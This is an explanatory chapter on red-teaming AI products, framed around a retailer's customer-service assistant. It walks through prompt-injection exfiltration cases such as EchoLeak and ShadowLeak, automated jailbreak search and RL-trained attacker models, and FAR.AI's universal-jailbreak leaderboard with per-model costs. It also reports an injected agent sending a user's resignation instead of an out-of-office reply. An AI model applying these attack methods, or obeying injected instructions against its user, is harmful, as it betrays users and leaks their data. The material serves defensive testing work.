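Few companies publish their rules for deciding whether a reply was a failure. Anthropic published its rules for cybersecurity after restoring access to Fable 5. They divide requests into four categories, in which "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
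| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (an attack on a system to assess its security), writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

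A tester can use this to identify both missed attacks, such as Fable 5 helping with ransomware, and false alarms, such as Fable 5 refusing to debug a program. The document also lists what these classifiers are not meant to catch, such as game cheating and scams that involve no malware, though separate classifiers block some of these. Anthropic also doesn't count it as a failure when someone gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, since the company publishes those prompts itself. NIST's taxonomy classifies this as a privacy attack. Both positions make sense, because whether a leaked prompt is harmful depends on what the operator put in it.

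The two dual-use categories are harder to apply. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and a transcript usually shows neither. A consultant testing a client's network might send the same messages as someone breaking into a stranger's. Anthropic blocks everything in the high-risk category for now, which gives testers a clear rule but also turns away many legitimate professionals.

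The line between high and low risk also moves over time. Anthropic wants to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so a tester has to know what other models can do that month. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, the attacker would have gained a great deal, but the same output today would give them nothing because every scanner detects it.

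Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests and block many others, so neither allowing nor blocking a single request counts as a failure. A tester could only compare the overall share of blocked low-risk requests with a target, and the published categories don't include one. Anthropic also says it may change the classifiers' behaviour based on experience, so test results should include the date of the specification used.

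The authorisation problem is easier for the retailer because its test can use sales records instead of the customer's wording. Two customers may tell the same story about a broken kettle when only one is telling the truth, but the records show who bought a kettle, when, and whether they have already been refunded.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

The retailer's supplier has presumably tested its model, which helps, but the supplier has never seen the retailer's order notes or refund tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model by itself may not work against a finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will probably miss important vulnerabilities.

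In one of the paper's cases, an application that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of a common video component. An attacker who uploaded a specially made file could have reached the service's internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Nobody could have found this flaw by prompting the model. The paper also cites research in which outsiders inferred the content of encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the tokens sent. There too the model worked as intended, and the fix was to change how the service transmitted its data.

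In other cases, the model and the software around it produce a failure together. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider with no account could steal internal information by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering, private material could leave the company without any visible sign.

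Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The flaw became public in June under the vulnerability catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft reported no known use against customers. EchoLeak was therefore a researchers' demonstration against a live product, with no evidence of data theft.

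Reddy and Gujral trace the flaw to a design decision to put emails from strangers into the same context as the company's internal documents, which let a stranger's text influence what Copilot did with those documents. They argue that if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, the attack would have failed whatever the email said. That restriction would also have made Copilot less useful to people whose projects involve outsiders. Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and didn't reproduce the attack, so some of their account of Microsoft's filters is inference.

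Someone testing only the model would probably have missed this leak. It required a mailbox open to strangers, a search that retrieved the email, access to private files and an automatic request to an outside server. The model followed instructions in a document and included a web address in its answer, both of which users often want it to do.

A canary in an internal document could have exposed the leak if somebody was checking the application's outgoing requests as well as its replies to users. Checking those requests may require records from several places. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw from 2025, ShadowLeak, in a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The agent sent its request from the provider's systems, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have recorded it. The provider fixed the flaw that August, and again there was no evidence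 of a public campaign against victims.

The retailer's testers gave fraudulent links only two attempts per combination because they trusted the link filter. But EchoLeak got past Copilot's filter for outside links, its classifier for prompt injections, and its limits on which sites its display could load content from. The testers should probably move some attempts from other parts of the plan to test whether their own filter works.

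### What the published lists add

Several organisations publish lists of known risks and attacks, and the retailer can compare its own lists with them. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, which released a new edition in August (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which covers the damage a model can do with tools and broad permissions.

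Earlier editions depended on practitioners' judgement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that for this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard against prompt injection and so fewer clear cases reach the databases.

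That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice injections or companies repaired them quietly. Invicti, a security vendor, goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat nearly every defence they tested. The retailer shouldn't change the priority of prompt injection in its plan because of these figures.

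The opposite is true of misinformation, which practitioners rank near the bottom but which is near the top in the incident data. The retailer's six outcomes include dangerous advice but not ordinary wrong answers, such as telling a customer that they have sixty days to return a kettle. The best use of a ranked list is to catch omissions like this one. Adding a seventh outcome would raise the number of combinations from 120 to 140.

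ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is more useful for planning the attempts. It groups attackers' techniques by purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 purposes and labels each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", so a tester with little time can begin with the more established ones. NIST's taxonomy covers attackers' goals and capabilities, so it helps most with the list of who might attack. It leaves out failures that involve no attacker, so it would not have helped the retailer think of wrong answers.

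The lists also give testers at different companies shared names for what they find, though the names don't always fit. Microsoft's team matches its methods to ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, "whenever possible". One of the two techniques in the distressed chatbot user case has no catalogue number. The team used only ATT&CK for the video component.

None of these lists can show that a search was complete. NIST says that its taxonomy and terms are not meant to be exhaustive. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes the NIST, MITRE and OWASP lists for each covering "only slices" of the problem. Cisco was presenting its own framework, but the growth of ATLAS supports the criticism. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that one phase of a project to extend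 the catalogue added more than 45 techniques and variants, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. Most such lists grow after somebody has found or imagined something new. OWASP's 2026 edition, for instance, explicitly mentions displays that automatically fetch outside content, a feature that EchoLeak had exploited the year before.

A flaw can also span several categories. Reddy and Gujral match the stages of EchoLeak to five entries in an older OWASP list. A team that tested each entry separately could find nothing alarming and miss the sequence that leaks the data.

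A category is also too broad to test completely. "We tested for all ten OWASP risks" could mean ten attempts or ten thousand. The retailer's testers would tell readers more by recording which combinations they tried, how many times they tried each one, and which version of the assistant they tested.

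## Searching by machine: scanners and attacker models

The retailer's two testers can make 960 attempts in a week, and a program could make that many in a morning. These programs differ mainly in where their attacks come from. A scanner sends attacks from a stored library. An attacker model is a language model instructed to attack another model, and it can revise its attempts in response to the target's replies. Some developers also train their attacker model with reinforcement learning.

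### Scanners

One popular scanner is garak, an open-source program from NVIDIA. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts. Probes are prompts meant to produce a particular kind of bad behaviour, and detectors are programs that check the replies for it. AppSec Santa, a site that compares security tools, counts more than 120 types of probe. According to Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025), the program works with many models directly and with most systems that accept requests through a standard web interface. The retailer can therefore run it against the whole assistant and not just the supplier's model.

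A scan is easy to repeat, so it works well as a routine check after each update. But it is largely a static test, and static tests made most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined look much stronger than they were. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that developers may tune their models to fixed benchmarks, which can create a false sense of security. A clean scan mainly shows that the assistant resists published attacks.

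Two other open-source tools, PyRIT and promptfoo, are often listed with garak as scanners, but both also generate new attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT uses an attacker model to write attacks over several turns of conversation, according to LLMArmor, a competing vendor. Promptfoo writes attacks for the specific application being tested. Its co-founder, Ian Webster, contrasts this with garak, which automatically varies attacks from a curated library but doesn't tailor them to the application. He recommends promptfoo for custom applications and agents, and garak for general vulnerability scanning. He has a product to promote, but the distinction is useful to the retailer because no public library contains an attack on its courier notes.

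Independent comparisons of scanners are scarce. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) tested four tools, including garak and PyRIT, on four models with about 5,000 prompts. The tools often misclassified the outcome of attacks, and the researchers published 1,000 labelled examples so that others could measure these errors. The tools have changed since then, but a scan that finds nothing is reassuring only if its detectors can recognise a successful attack.

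### The search loop

An attacker model usually works inside a loop run by ordinary code. For the retailer, the loop might go like this:

1. Choose a combination from the test plan that has had few or no attempts, such as an order note that produces an undeserved refund from a guest account.
2. Have the attacker model write an attempt.
3. Run the attempt on a test copy of the assistant.
4. Apply the test for that outcome, which here means checking the payment log.
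5. If the attempt worked, save it, provided that it differs enough from the successes already saved.
6. Add the result to the attacker model's input and continue until the budget runs out.

The test copy is important because a program making thousands of attempts on the live assistant could issue real refunds and leave strange notes on real orders.

A simple scanner lacks step 6, in which the attacker model uses its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the judge's comments to write the next attempt. If the assistant refuses a refund because the order number is missing, the next attempt can include one.

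### How capable the attacker needs to be

A small attacker model could save a retailer money. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested what difference the choice of attacker makes, using over 500 attacker-target pairs drawn from 27 models. Each attacker tried to make its target comply with 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using one published method that relies on a single message and another that builds up over a conversation. Safety training often makes a model refuse to attack others, so the researchers first removed that training from the 22 open models they used as attackers. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

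The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions in many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores did better, almost in a straight line (the rank correlation was above 0.84). Targets with higher scores held out better, and success fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. The researchers therefore modelled success as depending on the gap between the two:

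gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. Two equally capable models have a gap of 0. An attacker that scores 14% has a gap of about −3.55 against a target that scores 85%, and no attacker with a gap below −3.5 succeeded on more than 20% of the requests. A retailer that tests an expensive assistant with a cheap attacker may therefore get a clean result only because the attacker is much less capable than the assistant.

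The exam score is only a proxy for skill at attacking or defending. Three early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Scores in social science and psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because these attacks depend largely on persuasion.

The researchers also forecast that human red teaming will become less effective as models improve, but they represented a human attacker by an exam score of 89.8%. That score measures little of what a person can do, and it leaves out what people can achieve as a group. For example, contestants together outperformed the automated search of Nasr and colleagues.

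### Training the attacker

The attackers in that scaling study learn only within a single attack. Reinforcement learning lets an attacker retain what works from one attack to the next. The best-known commercial example involves Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, whose agent mode reads pages, clicks and types for the user.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained to find prompt injections that work on Atlas's browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had encountered the injected text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. Whether the final attack succeeds affects the model's training.

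The record gives much more guidance than a plain pass or fail. A pass-or-fail signal would be the same whether the agent ignored the injected text or began to follow it and stopped at a confirmation screen. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over theirs.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for its attacker model partly because the harm may come only after a long series of actions, which leaves the attacker with few successes to learn from. It says most earlier automated work produced simple failures, such as outputting a particular phrase or making one unwanted tool call, while its attacker can steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In a demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

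OpenAI also reports attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, though they might still resemble something in the research literature, as those of Nasr and colleagues did. It published no success rates, counts or costs. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The account is good evidence that a trained attacker can find serious flaws in a real product, but it doesn't establish how many it finds at a given cost.

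The retailer can't see its supplier's hidden reasoning, but it can give an attacker model the test copy's tool calls and logs. The attacker model may not need to be huge. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In their method, a larger model turns a plain-language goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme for the judge. The small model then writes attacks and receives a low reward for output that the program can't read as an attack, a slightly higher one for an attack that fails, and a high one for an attack that works.

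The researchers held some goals back from training and used garak's detectors to judge attacks aimed at them. The trained model beat its untrained version on these goals too. This matters to the retailer because nobody has trained an attacker model to obtain undeserved refunds for kettles.

### Three hundred attacks and one flaw

Suppose an attacker model finds that the retailer's assistant grants late refunds whenever the order note is in Portuguese. If the reward depends only on success, it favors writing more Portuguese notes, because each rewording gets the full reward while a different kind of attack will probably fail. An overnight run could produce 300 successful attacks that all exploit the same flaw.

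*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) notes that earlier adaptive attackers produced successful attacks with a limited range of meanings, or discovered only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. To find more varied attacks, a search has to be designed to try other methods even after one works.

Rainbow Teaming, an earlier system, used quality-diversity search, which typically divides possible attacks into cells, for example by type of harm and style of attack, and keeps the best attack in each. A new attack in an occupied cell is kept only if it beats the one already there, so the search has more to gain from filling empty cells. Rainbow Teaming produces new attacks by rewriting existing prompts, and Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) object in *AutoRed* that such rewrites stay close in meaning to the original prompts.

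Zymet and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, started with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 attack tactics that other researchers had gathered from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions for an attacker model. At each step, their program picks 500 combinations at random, and a very small neural network predicts how well each would work and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the prediction, with a wider curve where the uncertainty is greater. It tries the combination with the highest score, so an unfamiliar combination sometimes beats one with a better prediction. If the attack works, the program never uses that exact combination again.

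The researchers compared purely random combination with two settings of this method, one favouring exploration and the other favouring tactics that resemble earlier successes. The figures are success rates per attempt over 10,000 attempts.

| Target | Random | Favouring exploration | Favouring past success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

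Zymet and colleagues say their method also beat random combination on measures of diversity. The targets are fairly old open models, so success rates would probably be lower against today's commercial systems. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the success rate may fall when a search explores, though someone who wants distinct flaws may still prefer to accept the lower rate.

A search can also have a coverage requirement. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the share of harm categories in which at least one attack scores above a set threshold. If the retailer's search has produced refunds, leaks and insults but none of the other three outcomes in the plan, its coverage is 3/6, or 50%. The paper's method must reach both a minimum coverage and a minimum diversity,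 and finding more insults would not help it reach either.

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this search found 47 validated vulnerabilities in six categories. With the same budget, manual expert testing found 12, fixed templates found 18, and another automated method found 23. The comparison covers only one target model, and the researchers ran the competing methods themselves. Several categories, such as deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims), are also hard to judge from a reply.

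Diao and colleagues give their attacker model descriptions of many invented people instead of starting prompts. Before the program spends money on the target, another model estimates which attacks will work. Their hardest 820 prompts succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Four public sets of human-written prompts succeeded at most about 3% of the time against either model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Diao and colleagues selected the 820 for their expected success.

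Most of these measures compare the wording or meaning of attacks, and none counts flaws directly. A refund request for a kettle differs in meaning from one for a toaster, even if both exploit the same missing check. Two nearly identical messages can also exploit different flaws if they arrive by different routes. The retailer should probably define "different" by route, outcome and the tool involved, and use wording only as a last resort.

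### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published the results of a much larger search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a program could find universal jailbreaks for four leading models. The harmful requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The researchers assembled 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves. The others add something to the attack, change its form or follow up on the first reply. The researchers adapted the public versions because they expected AI companies to have blocked the exact originals. They tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million attacks that the techniques can form. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced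 red-teamer specified the other 500.

The researchers had 360 harmful goals, 72 for each of the five subjects. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the rest were more general but plainly harmful. Running every attack on every goal against four models would have taken 2.16 million runs, so they tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals per subject and kept it only if it worked on at least four. It then had to work on half of 24 further goals, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 to count as universal for that subject and model. The first stage took 240,000 runs and probably discarded few good attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it if the goals are independent.

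| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the subjects and models that were weak against random attacks were also weak against the expert's (the rank correlation was 0.93). A company without an expert could therefore use a random search to learn roughly where its defences are weak.

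The results also complicate the scaling study. A program broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times by combining known techniques, without an attacker model to react to their replies. Both models are far more capable than the attackers in that study, so a capable model with weak safeguards is evidently still easy to attack.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, obtained by dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 could be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is approximately

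price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The middle factor includes a correction for near-duplicates. The researchers measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to every attack. If n equally good jailbreaks all overlap by ρ, they count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

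separate ones. Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 count as about 1.8, and the estimated cost rises 5.5-fold.

For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the second estimate gives $206. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same model and subject because it uses the average. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone comparing prices should check which estimate each one uses. The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject. The technical report doesn't support this, because its $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, and it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

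The second estimate assumes an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, then fully checks only the promising ones on about a hundred. Without the quick first test, the typical cost rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The retailer could save money the same way by trying each new attack a few times before deciding whether to measure it properly.

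Timm and colleagues list several caveats. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The researchers used only static attacks. Methods that adapt to the target cost more but can be especially effective against the strongest systems, so the two zeros don't show that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand a determined attacker. They also tested the models in chat, without tools, and didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

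The judging also had errors. A reply counted as a success only if three automated checks agreed. Compared with people's labels on 600 replies, the checks counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. Such misses can hide a universal jailbreak, because an attack that works on 90% of goals would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% threshold. This probably affected the weaker models most, since the labelled sample included 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models and people found no successful jailbreaks among them.

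### What a distinct flaw costs

Suppose the retailer runs its own search with 50,000 queries at $0.01 each. The judge flags 400 replies, people confirm 80 of them, and those 80 come from nine flaws.

| Unit | Number | Computing cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 50,000 | $0.01 |
| Flagged reply | 400 | $1.25 |
| Confirmed finding | 80 | $6.25 |
| Distinct flaw | 9 | about $56 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but the retailer pays developers to repair flaws, so it should ask for the last one. The $56 excludes the wages of whoever checked the 400 replies, which could easily exceed the $500 spent on computing.

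The one cent has to cover the attacker model, the assistant and the judge. That might be enough for a short chat, but an injection that unfolds over a hundred actions would cost far more. Another $500 of testing will probably find fewer than nine more flaws, because the easiest ones tend to turn up first.

These figures depend heavily on the judge's error rates. In this example it wrongly flags 320 of about 49,900 failures, or 0.6%. At the 2.3% that FAR.AI measured, it would wrongly flag nearly 1,150. If it also missed 23.6% of the successes, the 80 confirmed findings would come from about 105 actual successes, and the 25 it missed might include a tenth flaw. Checking the payment log would produce far fewer errors of either kind, which is another reason to test for events where possible.

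### What the tools miss

A search program looks for the outcomes in its instructions. If those don't include wrong information about returns, the program can record nothing even when the application repeatedly says, incorrectly, that customers have sixty days to return a kettle. Sometimes the choice of judge unintentionally determines the goals. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that a model trained with a general content filter as its judge might learn to produce only profanity, even though the filter can detect many other things. Such filters have also been trained on few examples of data theft or malicious code.

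Other failures are harmful only because of the business they happen in. Suppose an umbrella seller asks the retailer's assistant how a rival's umbrellas are selling, and the assistant politely gives the correct sales figures for last week. The reply contains no insults, dangerous advice or customer addresses. Someone at the retailer would immediately recognise that the assistant shouldn't have shared those figures, but a general-purpose judge would need instructions saying that they are confidential.

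The judge may miss a success even when the goal is on the list. FAR.AI's automated checks missed 11% of the successes about cyberattacks but 33% of those about biology, so an average error rate can hide much worse performance on one subject. A judge that reads one conversation at a time would also miss a customer who splits a large refund across several chats.

Human testers and automated methods also tend to find different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods discover from a model's internal calculations. They add that automated methods haven't come up with some of the strategies people invented, several of which worked on many models.

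## Staffing a red team

A search program needs somebody to write its goals, check the replies it flags and test for the failures it misses. At the retailer, two people do all of this. Before hiring more, the retailer should work out which skills those two lack, because a third tester with the same background may mostly find the same flaws.

### Skills to keep and skills to borrow

| Skill | Use at the retailer | Who could supply it |
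|---|---|---|
| Application security | Checking whether the refund tool verifies who owns an order | Permanent tester |
| Triage | Reproducing a finding and recognising that 300 attacks exploit one flaw | Permanent tester |
| Machine learning | Setting up attacker models and measuring how often judges err | Engineer shared with another team |
| Subject expertise | Deciding whether advice about a scorched toaster cord is dangerous | Product-safety specialist, hired for a few days |
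| Languages | Writing natural Portuguese and reading the replies | Customer-service staff, borrowed for a few days |

Application security and triage are needed every week and require knowledge of the retailer's own systems, which an outsider would spend much of a short contract learning. The other skills are easier to hire on contract. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits outsiders for their knowledge of subjects such as regional politics, law and medicine. The expertise needed depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized areas including the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

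Subject experts may not know how people use a chatbot. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming or related work. One worked on a therapy chatbot and had brought in psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when an AI asked the questions, so the team had to shorten them. The retailer could pair its product-safety specialist with someone who answers customers' messages.

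### What four testers can cover

Suppose the retailer expands to four testers, each with 25 productive hours a week. The earlier plan assumed 40 hours, which left no time for meetings or retesting fixes. The 120 combinations of route, outcome and account take three hours each, or 360 hours in total. The team has 100 hours a week, so it finishes in 3.6 weeks.

If setting up accounts and confirming results takes one of the three hours, the other two leave time for 24 five-minute attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1-in-20 chance of triggering a flaw, 24 attempts have a 71% chance of revealing it.

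The calculation assumes that the assistant stays the same for 3.6 weeks. Some changes are cheaper to test than others:

| Change | Combinations to test | Time for four testers |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or rewritten instructions | All 120 | 3.6 weeks |
| A tool for changing delivery addresses, which adds one harmful outcome | 20 new ones | 3 days |
| Transcripts of phone calls, which add one route | 24 new ones | 3.6 days |

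The last two rows are minimums, because a new tool may also open up attacks through the old ones.

If the supplier replaces the model every three weeks, the team will have tested 100 combinations when it has to start again, and it will never reach the last 20 unless it changes the order. If instead a weekly change makes half of the existing results unreliable, a team that tests about 33 combinations a week will settle at about 67 with current results just before each change and 33 just after. Eight testers could just keep up, since retesting the 60 affected combinations would take 180 of their 200 weekly hours.

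Safeguards can change within weeks. Anthropic replaced a cybersecurity classifier within three weeks of releasing Fable 5. It also spent several weeks rewriting the rules its biology classifier follows, with advice from internal and outside experts. Detailed findings from launch week about what those filters blocked were soon out of date.

Having a program rerun the saved attacks after every change costs less than doubling the team, and it lets people concentrate on whatever is new. OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company used human testers' prompts as examples, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke policy. The rerun covers only attacks related to those the testers have already found, so a new model still needs some fresh human attempts.

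Testers may also get the product late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before public release. If the retailer's four testers receive the assistant a week before launch, they can cover 33 of the 120 combinations.

### People against programs

Studies that compare human testers with programs could help the retailer decide whether to pay for a fifth tester or for computing, but their results conflict.

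The largest study favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free practice site run by the researchers' security company, Dreadnode. Its 30 challenges included getting a model to reveal information it had been told to protect. Users chose their own methods, and the researchers later inferred from the logs who had used automation. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

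Those figures count each user once per challenge, however many attempts the user made. Only about 2% of individual attempts worked. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so much of the advantage may come from persistence. The labelling complicates the comparison, because the researchers initially labelled every session of ten or fewer requests as manual. Somebody who lost interest after four messages would probably count as a failure of the manual method. People who can write an attack program may also be better attackers in general.

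Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues caution that this partly reflects which challenges people automate, since people don't write programs for challenges they can quickly solve by hand. They recommend that people come up with ideas and programs try the variations. This is sensible advice, but their data don't clearly support it. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who relied on programs alone solved 76.9%. Perhaps many of those who mixed methods turned to a program only after getting stuck.

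In an older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people did better than automated attacks. Experienced testers at Scale AI, a data company, attacked several defences with 240 harmful requests. A tester had 30 minutes of ordinary chat to get each request answered. If the result was only partly successful, a second person started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a third person tried. Li, Han and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the same requests. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

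| Defence | People | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 52% | 8% |
| LAT | 75% | 10% |
| DERTA | 88% | 68% |

The human testers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to fit into a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, so the results may reflect the conversation format as much as the use of human testers. Newer attacker models can hold conversations too. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior. They also say human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

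The same study suggests that red teaming can take much longer when testers lack subject knowledge. The testers tried to recover answers to 43 biology questions from a model whose developers had tried to remove that knowledge. None of the testers had technical experience in biosecurity, and 30 minutes was too short, so the researchers removed the time limit. After 240 hours, the testers had succeeded on 22 questions (51%). That is about eleven hours per success, although the average successful attempt took only 20.5 minutes. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need subject expertise for this kind of task, but they didn't test any experts.

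### Why the results conflict

Whether a person or a program is better suited to an attack depends on the task. In one Crucible challenge, a program got a chatbot to reveal a protected database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person succeeded on the twelfth message by disguising the request. Li and colleagues found that requests involving harassment or bullying were harder for automated attacks than for people.

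Automation also depends on clear feedback. Crucible's users were looking for a specific hidden answer, so a program could run unattended until it detected that answer. Scale's testers had to judge whether a reply actually fulfilled a harmful request, and reviewers sometimes disagreed with them. At the retailer, a program would probably do best on refunds and worst on dangerous advice.

The people also differed greatly. Most of Scale's testers had already tested at least three leading models before release, while 41% of Crucible's users never solved a single challenge. Nasr and colleagues point out that most entries in an open contest may come from beginners or from people who repeatedly resubmit the same thing, so the average entrant's results understate how well human testing works. Pooling a crowd's results can overstate it. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of finding a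 flaw, at least one will find it 89% of the time. This partly explains why that study's contestants, as a group, beat the search program.

The instructions given to testers can also change the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some instructions only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and divided it into categories.

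The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were very general or very specific than when they were in between. Instructions that included examples of harm also did better, whereas those that defined the harm did worse. The attacker was a language model, so people might respond differently to the same instructions. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more distinct flaws.

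The retailer would learn more from its own trial. It could give a tester and a program the same twenty combinations and the same budget, then count the distinct flaws each finds. If a tester costs $60 an hour and a query costs one cent, an hour of testing costs as much as 6,000 queries.

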